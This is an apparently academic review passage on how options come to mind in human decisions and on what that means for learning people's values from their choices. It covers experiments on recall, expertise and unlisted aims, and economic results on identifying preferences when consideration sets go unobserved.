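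Phillips and colleagues explained the choices with a two-step model. A word enters the considered set with probability proportional to

exp(β₁ · (w · past value + (1 − w) · present value))

and the person then chooses within the set by softmax over present value alone. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of influence that belongs to past value. Present value appears in the first step because a rough cue, such as a word's length, can suggest which words have many lines before anyone counts them.

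This model explained the choices of 205 people better than the alternatives did, including models with no considered set. The average w was .17, but about half the participants had a w below .1. Past value thus influenced some people and had almost no effect on others, so a learner that used the average for everyone would often be wrong. Phillips and colleagues gave a memory test at the end and left out any word that a participant could not recall, which makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. They could estimate w only because they had set both values of every word themselves, and a reward learner usually has neither those values nor a memory test.

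The experiment also connects decisions with the quick judgments of possibility that Phillips had studied. People who had to answer fast tended to say that low-value words had been impossible to choose during training, but people who had to wait before answering did not.

### Looking for the worst option

General value was irrelevant in the tasks so far, but in the last two studies by Morris and colleagues it was the opposite of what people needed. Half of the 387 people in Study 8 named the meal they would most want someone to cook for them that night, and the other half named the meal they would least want. Those looking for the worst meal were over six times as likely to report a liked food as those looking for the best meal were to report a disliked one. They had not misunderstood the task, since about three quarters of people in both groups picked the most fitting food from their own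 list.

Morris and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that value is just one more cue for searching memory. A car buyer can look for cars above $20,000 as easily as for cars below that price. If people searched memory by value in the same way, they would find disliked foods as easily as liked ones, but they did not. However, the same doubt applies here as to the dinner studies, because people may know more foods they like than foods they dislike.

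Study 9 removed that doubt by using months, exactly half of which were above average. After training with slightly variable rewards, people named either the best month or the worst. Good months intruded on the search for the worst more than bad months intruded on the search for the best (β = .57, 395 people). This figure combines two rounds of data. The first, with 135 people, found a large effect (1.2, p < .001), but the second, with 260, found a small one that was not significant (.25, p = .18). Morris and colleagues call the combined result preliminary, so the claim that people cannot reverse the bias still rests mainly on the worst-meal study.

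### Why a biased generator can be efficient

Devaluation makes the habit of thinking of favorite foods that the doctor has forbidden look worse than it is, because the experimenter has deliberately broken the usual link between general and present value. Morris and colleagues simulated what happens when some of that link remains. Their agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up general values takes no time, working out the present value of one action takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. The agent works out the present values of the K actions with the highest general value, carries out the best one, and repeats this until the time runs out. A larger K improves each choice but leaves time for fewer choices.

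One can work out approximate results from these assumptions. For a correlation of .5 between general and present value, and with values measured in standard deviations above the average action, they are:

| Method | Number of choices | Value per choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest general value | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| Take the best of the top five by general value | 34.2 | 2.45 | 84 |
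| Take the best of five random actions | 34.2 | 1.16 | 40 |
| Take the best of all 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

In the simulation, the best number of options to evaluate (K) ranged from 2 to 12 for correlations of .25, .5 and .75. The two to four options that people typically report fall within that range. When the correlation was perfect, K = 1 was best because further thinking wasted time. Acting on general value alone was also best when actions were quick to carry out and the correlation was fairly high. When there were only 20 possible actions and they took a long time to carry out, evaluating all of them did nearly as well as evaluating a few. Choosing from a random set was never best.

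The simulation favors fast decisions because the agent uses the time it saves on thinking to take more actions. Morris and colleagues note that it does not cover decisions people make once, such as where to go to college. It also assumes that the agent knows every action's average value exactly and can find the top few among 1,000 without taking any time. That ability is a large part of what a theory of option generation has to explain.

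In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a later model based on a different constraint, the memory and time it takes to tailor actions to the situation. In their simulations of agents with 32 actions in 16 situations, drawing options by general value helped when an agent considered few actions and tailored its behavior only a little. The advantage faded as behavior became more tailored, and it vanished when the agent corrected for having drawn generally good actions too often.

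Liu and Gershman also ran an experiment that shows how such behavior could mislead a learner. On each trial, the 75 people in the analysis saw one of six images and pressed one of seven keys. For each image, one key earned 1 point, five lost 0.18, and a safety key, the same one for every image, earned 0.2. The safety key was never the best choice, but it had by far the highest general value, since each of the others earned only about 0.02 on average. When people had half a second to respond instead of two, they pressed the safety key more and used fewer different keys. A learner that assumed they were weighing all seven might conclude that they preferred a small reward to a large one. However, Liu and Gershman recorded which keys people pressed, not which ones came to mind, and a hurried person may choose the safety key because there is no time to remember which key goes with the image.

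### Usefulness, frequency and relevance

In their 2019 review, Phillips and colleagues wrote that people by default consider actions that are likely and usually good, which they described as having "general practical utility". They argued that the main function of this bias is plausibly to help people make decisions.

The months studies give this theory its best support, because the experimenters assigned the values at random. But a month might have come to mind because people had chosen it often, rather than because it was valuable. In Study 4, a perfect player would have picked the month worth twelve points 22 times and never picked the month worth one point. Morris and colleagues addressed this in Study 6 by giving six months the same value. They paired three of these mostly with worse months and three mostly with better ones, so that people chose the first three about 13 times each and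 the others about 6 times each. The months people had chosen more often were not significantly more likely to come to mind (β = .12, p = .29), and a Bayes factor of about 26 favored no effect.

That result is less conclusive than it appears, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −.10 to .35 and so includes an effect as large as that of value. The difference of seven choices is also much smaller than the difference of up to 22 in Study 4. If each extra choice added the same amount, the estimated effect of frequency at a difference of 22 would be about large enough to produce the whole effect of value in Study 4.

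In Study 3, Morris and colleagues repeated the dental-surgery task and also asked 105 people how often they ate each food. General value predicted what came to mind better than frequency did (β = .34 against .12). But they again assumed equal numbers of foods on each side of the midpoint. Most people probably eat a few dishes often and many rarely. If so, this assumption understates the effect of frequency. The flubbing task, in which frequency and goodness combined multiplicatively, is another reason to expect that both matter.

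Frequency may also influence the choice itself. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024) reports that in three tasks people favored actions they chose often across situations. In the theory Liu and Gershman use, an option's softmax weight is multiplied by how often the person chooses it overall. An option the person hardly ever chooses therefore has a weight close to zero, however good it is in the present situation. A learner that observes only choices would have difficulty distinguishing such an option from one that never came to mind.

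A different objection is that value may be the wrong concept. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind? Samples from relevance-based feature spaces*, point out that people asked to think of crimes presumably think of ones like murder rather than jaywalking, though jaywalking is less bad. They had 123 people list members of familiar categories, such as zoo animals and vegetables, and had others rate each member on various features. Several features that predicted which zoo animals came to mind were unrelated to value, such as being active by day, or undesirable, such as being dangerous. The best predictors tended to be features that people find easy to search by (r = .61 across seven categories). On this account, general value guides thoughts about dinner because it is an important feature of food, so people looking for the worst meal still think of tacos because tacos are usually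 a good dinner.

In *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, Mills and Phillips (2023) added a decision-making task to the listing of zoo animals, which involves no decision. They proposed that things come to mind according to how useful considering them is likely to be. This is close to general practical utility, but the difference matters for reward inference because a dangerous option can be worth considering and still be a bad choice. If a person never chooses such an option, they may have considered and rejected it. The extra recall of the very worst months suggests that this sometimes happens.

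An option that someone considers and rejects can also be evidence of what they like. The four studies in *Inverse option generation* found that people draw this inference about each other. In the paper's example, a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple mentions pizza, burritos and penne alfredo before deciding on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos might occur to anyone because they are common, but penne alfredo is unusual enough to suggest that the friend especially likes it, which a learner that saw only the stir-fry would miss.

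## Options produced by experts and by people with everyday problems

In the dinner and months tasks, an option's quality depended on the participant's taste or on an arbitrary rule about letters. Other decisions have options that an outsider can grade. A computer can score a chess move, including one the player never thought of, and judges can rate a plan for raising money. These grades help show whether the options people miss are mostly poor ones, which a learner would be right to rate low.

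### Chess and handball

*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) studied the moves that skilled players think of. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* (Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips, 2022) summarizes the main result as showing that the first move that comes to an expert's mind is often the best one. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) cites the same experiment as evidence that even experienced players miss good moves. Both can be true, since a player may usually start with a strong move and still overlook the strongest one in some positions.

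In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) asked handball players to think of actions under heavy time pressure. The first actions tended to be the best, and later ones got worse. Johnson and Raab proposed that people who know a task well think of options roughly in order of how well they fit the situation, so they can stop after a few and take the first. According to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022), the players chose their first option more than 60% of the time. Players who thought of more options made poorer and less consistent choices, though this may be partly because players who see no good action keep looking.

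Medvegy and colleagues tested the same idea on 34 chess players, ten of them masters with ratings of about 2,500. Each player saw four positions. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to add other moves they were considering, and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, graded the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

Players came up with about three moves on average, and the quality of the moves, but not the number, differed reliably between skill levels. Masters chose better moves than the next group down, both after 15 seconds and at the end. Extra time improved the weaker group's choices but not the masters'. Across all players, quality fell from the first move they came up with to the second, and again from the second to the third.

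Expertise therefore seems to change which options come to mind more than how many. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves. A learner that assumes a master considered them all will treat about 27 moves she never looked at as moves she rejected. It will still usually be right to rate those moves lower, because the moves that occur to her are among the best available.

That reasoning may not extend far below master level. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players recruited through the German chess association, most of them weaker than the experts in the original sample. Their first moves were not clearly better than their later ones, though their quick choices were no worse than their considered ones. The decline in quality from first move to third is the main reason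 to think that the moves a master never reached were even worse. Without that decline, a move that a player overlooked could easily be as good as the one they played. However, both experiments used the same four positions, so the skill level at which first moves become better than later ones is uncertain.

Chess and handball also have a goal that everyone knows, which is why researchers can grade the options. A reward learner usually has to infer the goal, so it can't check whether a person's first thoughts serve it well. It would have to estimate expertise from something else, such as a rating or years of practice.

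### Problems with no agreed answer

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same decline in problems that nobody trains for. Their 477 participants read about situations such as a partner who needs a medicine they can't afford, or a friend whose arm is trapped in a crevice on a hike with no phone signal. For each situation, participants listed six or eight things they could do, in order. Some then rated how good each of their options was, and others rated how rational.

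Average ratings fell steadily from the first option to the last. The correlations between position and rating were close to perfect (.99 for goodness and .95 for rationality, ignoring the sign), but the researchers computed them from six or eight averages, so they show how regular the decline was, not how steep. Participants also had to fill all the slots, so someone who would normally stop at three ideas had to come up with three more. Those would tend to be worse however people generate options in ordinary life. The first idea was also not always sensible. One participant's first suggestion for the trapped friend was to cut her arm off, and the fourth was to ask friends for help.

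To compare options across people, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model that turns each phrase into 384 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. People's first options were the most alike, and their later ones differed more. If a hundred people respond to a problem in the same way, they may share only the association that brought that response to mind first, but a learner may conclude that they share a strong preference for it.

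The later options in a person's lists were more similar across problems than the earlier ones. People seemed to fall back on all-purpose answers such as doing nothing or asking someone for help. A learner that watched a person face several unfamiliar problems might see these answers repeatedly and infer that the person prefers being passive or having company.

Thinking of more options may improve the best one without improving the rest. Del Missier and colleagues gave 141 students six minutes for each of three problems: parking in a city center, raising funds for a children's charity and saving energy at home. Judges rated every option for usefulness. Students who listed more options tended to have a better best option for the charity (r = .27) and for energy (r = .31). This is partly because the best of ten ideas will usually be better than the best of three, even if the ideas are no better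 on average. Students with longer lists did not tend to have a better best option for parking. For parking and the charity, the other options on longer lists tended to be slightly worse.

The students also picked the option they thought best from their own list. The number of options they listed was almost unrelated to the quality of that pick (correlations of −.01, .08 and .14). So giving a demonstrator more time to think may help them come up with a better option without improving their demonstration.

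### Searching memory

Experiments by Morris and colleagues suggested that an option's general value helps bring it to mind. On a different account, a cue such as the words "fast food" activates whatever a person most strongly associates with it in memory. Each retrieved item then cues the next, and the search continues until the person gives up or changes the cue. On this account, people will often fail to think of an excellent option if they only weakly associate it with the cue.

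Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, built a model of choice around this kind of search. They asked 2,811 people to choose a favorite in one of six categories, including fast food chains, fruit, running shoes and fish for dinner. Some chose from a menu and others had to think of the options themselves. Several menu items, among them McDonald's, apples and salmon, were chosen less often by people who saw the menu. This would not happen if people without a menu had every option in mind, because a menu could then only take options away, and anyone whose favorite was missing would switch to an item on it. The items chosen less often tended to be those that came to mind most easily for a separate group of 256 people, who listed as many members of each category as they could.

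The model gives the probability that someone without a menu chooses item i:

P(i) ∝ Σ R(m) · C(i | m), where the sum runs over every possible set of considered options m

R(m) is the probability that the set m comes to mind, and C(i | m) is the probability of choosing i from that set by softmax. Zhang and colleagues estimated R from the lists, treating recall as a random walk that starts at the category's name and steps from item to associated item. They estimated C from the people who had menus. They then predicted the choices of the people without menus, with no further adjustment. An R² of 1 would mean they predicted each item's share perfectly.

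| What the model assumes about people without a menu | Mean R² over six categories |
|---|---|
| They recall some options and choose among those by value | 0.94 |
| They have every option in mind and choose by value | 0.69 |
| They recall some options and choose among those at random | 0.53 |
| They take the first option they recall | 0.22 |
| Either value or ease of recall drives each choice | 0.67 |
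| Either value or the first option recalled drives each choice | 0.77 |

The second row gives the assumption made by a softmax learner that uses a complete list of options. Under this assumption, accuracy for fast food was 0.45, compared with 0.96 for the full model.

This error would distort an estimate of values. Suppose people like two chains equally, but the first always comes to mind and the second only 40% of the time. People will choose the first chain on the 60% of occasions when it alone comes to mind and on half of the rest, or 80% of the time in total. A learner that treats both chains as always in mind, with β = 1, will estimate the first chain's value to be about 1.4 higher than the second's (the natural logarithm of 80/20), though the two are equal.

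However, the effect of remembering a brand depends on what else the person remembers. People recalled Adidas nearly as often as Nike, but only Nike was chosen much more often when there was no menu. People who remembered both usually chose Nike, and few forgot Nike. A learner therefore couldn't correct its estimates by subtracting the same amount for every familiar brand.

The poor result for taking the first option contrasts with the result for the handball players. Zhang and colleagues tried giving earlier items an advantage beyond their value and ease of recall, but this added little. One explanation is that practice teaches players to associate a situation with actions that work in it, while a shopper associates "fast food" with whatever is most familiar. Time pressure may also matter, since the handball players had much less time to compare options.

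These results don't show whether memory or value explains what comes to mind. Memory and value were correlated in every category (from .42 to .84), and people asked to list fast food chains may begin with the ones they like. Value could also act through memory, if people form stronger associations with things that have rewarded them. The months tasks, where the values were random, suggest that reward can make an item easier to recall. But Zhang and colleagues also found that people often failed to retrieve options they valued highly, so value can't fully explain which options come to mind.

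The model is also limited as a guide for a reward learner because the lists, the menu choices and the free choices came from three different groups. It predicts what share of a group will choose each option, but it doesn't show whether a particular person recalls their own favorites more readily than other people do.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned the brains of 28 people. Choosing without a menu engaged areas associated with memory retrieval more than choosing from a menu did. It also strengthened the connection between one of these areas and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in valuing options. Scans cannot show that either area is necessary. That would require studies of people with damage to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that dementia disrupts the retrieval areas, so a clinical test that supplies the options may fail to detect the difficulties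 patients have in daily life. An assistant that learned from such a patient's behavior could mistake an activity the patient no longer thinks of for one they no longer enjoy.

### Why some people think of more options than others

In the experiment by Del Missier and colleagues, some students produced two valid options for a problem and others six or seven times as many. People who listed many options for one problem tended to list many for the others (an average correlation of .46). The researchers wanted to know whether memory alone could explain these differences or whether people also construct options by another process, called ideation. They measured ideation by asking students for unusual uses of objects such as a brick.

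Tests of recall, attention and reasoning together explained only 2% to 5% of the variation in the number of options people produced. The brick test explained a further 14% to 19%, even after the researchers had accounted for how quickly people could list words. Most of the variation remained unexplained. The brick test may have explained more than the other tests partly because it resembles the option task, since both ask for as many ideas as possible in a few minutes. Recalling pairs of words learned half an hour earlier may also be a poor measure of how well someone searches a lifetime of experience.

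*The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making*, a study of 157 people, supports the idea of a general ability to generate options that carries over from one everyday situation to another. Verbal fluency, working memory, ideation and processing speed all predicted this ability. The result is mildly encouraging for reward learning, because a reward learner could use a person's behavior in some settings to estimate how widely they tend to search in others.

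The situation also matters. In *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations*, Schweizer, Schmalenberger and colleagues (2016) gave 48 students eight seconds to think of responses to each of 70 situations, such as getting lost in a new city. Citing their group's earlier work, they report that people think of more options in familiar situations, and that those with better long-term memory think of more overall. They argue that people mostly retrieve options in familiar situations but have to create them in unfamiliar ones. Similarly, Del Missier and colleagues found that knowledge and experience helped only with saving energy at home, the most familiar of their three problems.

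People in unfamiliar situations are likely to overlook more of their feasible options, and they lack the practice that makes an expert's first thoughts good. Someone's behavior in their first week in a new job or a foreign country is probably weaker evidence of what they reject than their behavior a year later.

Experience also varies between people for reasons unrelated to ability. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out in *The Origins of Options* that people lack many options because they never invented them and nobody passed them on. Two people with the same values but different upbringings could therefore behave quite differently, and a learner that assumed they had the same options would attribute the difference to their values.

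### Aims that people fail to list

Asking people what they want, instead of guessing from their behavior, has a similar limitation, because the answer to an open question also has to come to mind. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list every aim that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked the aims that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 and marked which of those they had already written down.

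| Decision | People | Aims ticked | Already listed | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People in the last group were in the middle of the decision and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they still missed more than half of the aims they later ticked.

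People may tick anything reasonable on a list, so the importance of the missed aims matters more than their number. The executive students ranked their aims a week later, and 35% had failed to list the one they ranked first. The internship group rated the missed aims at 6.8 out of 9 on average and the aims they had listed at 7.4. They gave 4.7 to improving their communication skills, which only five of them had ticked, and 2.9 to an aim the researchers had made up. So they were not rating everything highly, though aims they had ticked were bound to score better than aims most of them hadn't ticked.

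Differences in wording probably don't explain the gaps either. Students could match one broad aim to several items on the master list, and some did so generously. One decided that "provides an enjoyable environment" covered making good networking contacts. If anything, such generous matching makes the count of missed aims too low.

An aim missing from a list may still affect the decision. A student who forgets to list living near family might find that it matters once an offer arrives from a distant city. The student's choices would then reveal an aim that the list left out, so a learner could infer the student's values better from the list and the choices together than from either alone.

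In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried to find out why people leave out so many of their own aims. They asked students who had listed their aims in buying a poster why they had missed some. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought enough. The researchers also went back to the first group of business students and sorted their aims into four categories. Students had listed an average of 2.60 aims from the category they covered best and 0.58 from the one they covered worst, which the researchers took as evidence of narrow thinking. But chance would produce nearly the same gap. If someone had four relevant aims in each category and listed six of the sixteen at random, they would list an average of about 2.5 from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the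 one they covered worst.

Their tests of prompts are more useful for designing questions for a learner to ask. People shown four sample aims listed no more of their own than people shown none, and later recognized more missed aims on the master list (10.8 against 7.9). In another experiment, 295 students listed their aims for an internship, then tried again. Those who simply reviewed their list for anything missing added 0.55 aims on average, and four in five added nothing. Those who first read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant aims, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.77. Those who read the same message and were asked for at least nine more added 4.87.

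Across the experiment, students rated the added aims about as important as the original ones (7.23 versus 7.28). An assistant that asks "Is there anything else?" and hears "no" therefore learns little about whether the person's list is complete.

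## What choices alone can and cannot reveal

When a learner cannot rely on people to list their aims, observing more of their choices helps only if people with different values, or with different options in mind, would choose differently. Economists call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it, and they have studied which parts of a choice are identifiable. Their results also apply to machines that learn from behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economists' models of choice over time alongside inverse reinforcement learning. It shows that both fields arrive at the same softmax formula and face the same difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behavior.

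### A likelihood with two stages

A learner that allows for option generation can use the same two-stage form as the model by Zhang and colleagues of choices among fast food chains and running shoes. It adds up every set of options that might have come to mind, with softmax choice within each:

P(o) = Σ μ(C) · [exp(β · v(o)) / Σ exp(β · v(x))]

The outer sum runs over every set C that contains o, and the inner sum over every option x in C. μ(C) is the probability that exactly the options in C come to mind. Zhang and colleagues could estimate this first stage from other people's lists, but a learner that sees only choices has to infer both stages at once. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) traces the general model with unobserved option sets to Manski in 1977.

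There are far more unknowns than observed percentages. Three options form seven possible considered sets, whose probabilities must add up to one, so μ has six free numbers. The values add two more, since only differences in value matter, for a total of eight unknowns. But a record of choices among three options contains only two independent percentages. With ten options, there are 1,031 unknowns and nine independent percentages.

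Suppose someone cooks pasta on 60% of evenings, curry on 30% and leftovers on 10%. One explanation is that all three come to mind every evening and their values differ. With β = 1, pasta is then worth 1.79 more than leftovers (the natural logarithm of 60/10) and curry 1.10 more. Another explanation is that only one dish comes to mind each evening, with those same frequencies, and the person likes all three equally. Both explanations fit perfectly, and both kinds of explanation can be constructed for any percentages on any fixed menu. In the second explanation, values have no effect on behavior, so the person could even like leftovers best.

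Watching a thousand more dinners would make the three percentages more precise without favoring either explanation. Under Bayes' rule, the explanations' relative credibility would stay as it was in the learner's prior. If someone read out all three dishes before dinner, however, the percentages would stay the same under the first explanation, while each dish would be chosen a third of the time under the second.

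### Drawing options repeatedly

Real people usually have more than one option in mind, which might seem to help. Suppose options come to mind one at a time, as independent draws from a generator g, where g(a) is the probability that any one draw produces option a. After n draws, a has come up about n · g(a) times. If each occurrence counts as a separate candidate in the softmax choice, the total weight of a is n · g(a) · exp(β · v(a)). The n cancels, and as the number of draws grows the choice probability approaches

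P(a) = g(a) · exp(β · v(a)) / Σ g(x) · exp(β · v(x)), where the sum runs over every option x

Since g(a) equals exp(ln g(a)), this is ordinary softmax with ln g(a) + β · v(a) in place of β · v(a). The learner can identify that sum but not its two parts. With β = 1, an option that comes up a tenth as often as another must be worth 2.3 more to be chosen equally often. Other theories lead to the same formula. In the theory Liu and Gershman use, the person's overall habits take the place of g. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) describes another theory, by Mattsson and Weibull, in which departing from a default pattern of choice takes effort and the default distorts softmax.

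If the person instead ignores repeats, every option that the generator can produce eventually turns up and counts once. The choice then becomes an ordinary softmax over all of them, which no longer depends on g, so values can be inferred from choices. But this takes many draws. In the table, option A makes up 90% of draws and option B 10%. B is worth 2.2 more, so with β = 1 a person who always had both in mind would choose B 90% of the time.

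| Number of draws | Share choosing B if repeats count | Share choosing B if repeats do not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 37% |
| 20 | 44% | 79% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% |

The people in the dinner studies typically reported two to four options, so they fall nearer the top of this table than the bottom. After five draws, a learner that assumed full consideration would get the order of A and B wrong whether or not repeats counted.

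### Taking an option away

Choices from several menus can reveal more than choices from one, though not in every model. If the model assumes endless draws with repeats counted, removing an option leaves the odds between the remaining options unchanged, as it would for a softmax chooser who considered everything. Comparing menus helps when the person considers only some of the options, because the effect of removing an option then depends on whether the person was considering it.

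*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option a person wasn't considering doesn't change which other options they consider. Someone who never thinks of the noodle bar will think of the same places after it closes, though hearing about the closure might remind them of noodles. If a person chooses x when y is available but something other than x when y is removed, the set of options they consider must have changed, so they must have been considering y. Since they chose x while considering y, they prefer x to y.

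One of their examples shows how far this can depart from the usual reading of choices. A supermarket has two aisles, each with room for two products, and a shopper looks only at the first. She likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The supermarket puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and adds t only if there is still space. It never puts x and y in the same aisle, because both come in big boxes.

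| In stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

Removing y changes her choice from z to x, so she prefers z to y. Removing z then changes her choice from x to t, so she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y. Yet she never buys x while y is in stock, and she buys y when the shop has only those two. A learner that assumed she saw everything in the shop would conclude that she prefers y to x.

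This method can work only when choices look inconsistent. If a single ranking of all the options explains everything a person does, Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer nothing, because the person may have considered every option or only the one they chose. A learner can therefore infer least about someone with very regular habits. Assuming that people always consider at least two options solves this, because a person with only two options must then be considering both, and their choice shows which one they prefer. People's reports of two to four options make the assumption plausible, but a learner would still need to see choices between every pair, and people outside a laboratory rarely have only two options.

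A good fit is also only weak evidence that limited attention is the right explanation. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) notes that the theory can explain every possible pattern of choices among three options, and 324 of the 864 possible patterns among four. It also shows that several rival theories, including one about temptation, each predict exactly the same choices as a special case of limited attention. A shopper who avoids the cake aisle because cake would tempt her may look just like one who does not think of cake.

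### When options come to mind by chance

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that a person always makes the same choice from a given menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) instead use how often each option is chosen. In their model, each option comes to mind with its own fixed probability, independently of the others. The person takes the best option that comes to mind, or nothing if none does. The probability of choosing an option is therefore the probability that it comes to mind multiplied by the probability that nothing better does.

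Suppose a person prefers x to y, but x comes to mind 40% of the time and y 80%. They choose x whenever they think of it. They choose y when they think of y but not x, which happens 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time.

| Available | Chooses x | Chooses y | Chooses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| y only | | 80% | 20% |
| x only | 40% | | 60% |

The person chooses y 48% of the time and x 40% of the time, so a softmax learner would rate y higher. But removing x raises y to 80%, while removing y leaves x at 40%. This shows that the person prefers x, because only the worse option loses choices when the other is available.

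Even without knowing the preference, the learner can also work out how often x comes to mind. To do this, it needs a third option, z, and how often the person takes nothing from each pair. If z comes to mind half the time, the person takes nothing 12% of the time from x and y, 30% from x and z, and 10% from y and z. The probability that x does not come to mind is √(0.12 × 0.30 / 0.10) = 0.6, so x comes to mind 40% of the time. Manzini and Mariotti prove that when the data cover every menu and fit the model, only one ranking and one set of probabilities can produce them.

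Their result depends on people sometimes taking nothing, but most people eat something for dinner. If the person in the example keeps thinking until x or y comes to mind, they choose x 45% of the time and y 55%. Someone who prefers y would produce the same figures if x came to mind 50% of the time and y 37.5%. Removing either option raises the other to 100% whichever one the person prefers, so it no longer reveals the preference. Reward learners often face the same problem, because many demonstrations record only the occasions when someone did something.

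The model also assumes that tastes stay the same. Manzini and Mariotti point out that a person who is "in the mood" for x on 40% of occasions, and otherwise would rather have nothing, makes the same choices as one who always wants x but thinks of it 40% of the time. They suggest telling the two apart by how a diner reacts when a waiter brings a better dish than the one ordered. A diner who had not thought of the dish will be pleased, and one who was not in the mood for it will be annoyed. So even in the model with the best identification result, a learner can use choices to distinguish "never thought of it" from "did not want it" only by assuming that wants do not vary.

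A third condition is that an option's chance of coming to mind does not depend on which other options are available. Manzini and Mariotti show that without any such limit, every preference ranking is consistent with every set of choice percentages in which each available option has some chance of being chosen. They defend fixed probabilities partly with market data on brands, but thoughts that compete for a few seconds of attention may behave differently. *Attention Overload* (2021) makes the weaker assumption that adding rivals can lower an option's chance of coming to mind but never raise it. Choices still reveal something about preferences under this assumption, but it may also be too strict for memory, where one thought often cues another.

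The experiments on dinners and months suggest a further complication, which is that an option's value affects whether it comes to mind. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a person who starts with a few options and adds others associated with them. The person's preferences can influence which associations they follow. Some patterns of choice can arise only if preferences affect what the person considers, so a learner could sometimes detect this influence. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) allows the tastes of people in a group to be related to the options they consider, but requires the mix of tastes to stay the same from menu to menu.

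### Changing prices instead of menus

Prices vary more often than menus do, but Bhattacharya and Martin show that even a complete record of demand at every price and income would not, on its own, reveal whether people don't buy a product because they never considered it or because they dislike it. They assume that the products each buyer considers stay the same as prices change, but they let tastes and considered products be related in any way. For every such group of buyers, they construct a second group that considers every product and makes the same choices. To do this, they move the values of the products each buyer considers into the range from 0 to 1, keeping their order, and give every other product a value between −2 and −1. This replaces a buyer who had never thought of a product with one who dislikes it so much that no price cut would lead them to buy it.

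They also prove that an economist can still calculate how much a price rise would hurt these buyers. A family that never buys a certain car loses nothing when the car's price goes up, whether they dislike the car or have never heard of it. This result is useful for evaluating a tax but less useful for a reward learner, which may need to know what the family would do if someone mentioned the car. Families who dislike the car and families who have never heard of it would respond differently.

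Choices can distinguish people who consider a product and reject it from people who don't consider it, provided that everyone who considers it would take it at a low enough price. If a seller offers people more and more money to take a car and the share who accept levels off at 70%, the other 30% are not considering it. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a choice between two options whose features vary so widely that in some cases almost everyone would prefer one and in others almost everyone would prefer the other. Raising the payment is a difficult test in practice because an enormous payment would attract attention, so people who had not been considering the car would start to.

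Another approach compares how demand for each of two products responds to the other's price. If buyers consider everything, and their income does not affect which product they prefer, the two responses should be equal, so a difference looks like a sign of limited consideration. But Bhattacharya and Martin construct an example in which buyers consider everything and the responses differ because buyers get more out of extra money when they own one of the products. They also show that the responses can be equal when consideration is limited. The test therefore depends on its assumption about income, and estimates from real markets rely on similar assumptions.

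Some recent results use richer records. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) studies menus that may depend on people's tastes, so the choices observed from a menu can differ from those the whole population would make. It proves that choice frequencies and how often each menu occurs in different markets are enough to recover the population's choices. Inferring preferences from those choices is a separate step, which it leaves to earlier work. It also cites Dardanoni and colleagues (2023), who identify both preferences and limits on thinking from the same people's choices across several menus. A household robot's log of what its owner did would usually contain neither kind of record.

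*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) treats whatever a person has chosen before as the considered set, which avoids having to infer the missing options. The estimates become correct as data accumulate, provided the person follows softmax with the same choice probabilities on every occasion. This can work because, as in the worked example with options A, B and C, the odds between A and B do not depend on C. The method produces no value for an option the person has never chosen, which for C is better than producing a very low one.

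### Separating values from planning

Nearly all of these results assume that people choose the best option that comes to mind, or usually one of the better ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior. The planner includes every bias and limitation, and therefore option generation. They also suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations, including of choices from new menus, would add nothing.

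Any reward at all is compatible with this behavior, because for each reward there is some planner that turns it into exactly what the person does. Among the pairs that fit are these:

| How the person plans | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Doing anything except what they do |
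| The reverse of how they really plan | The opposite of what they really value |

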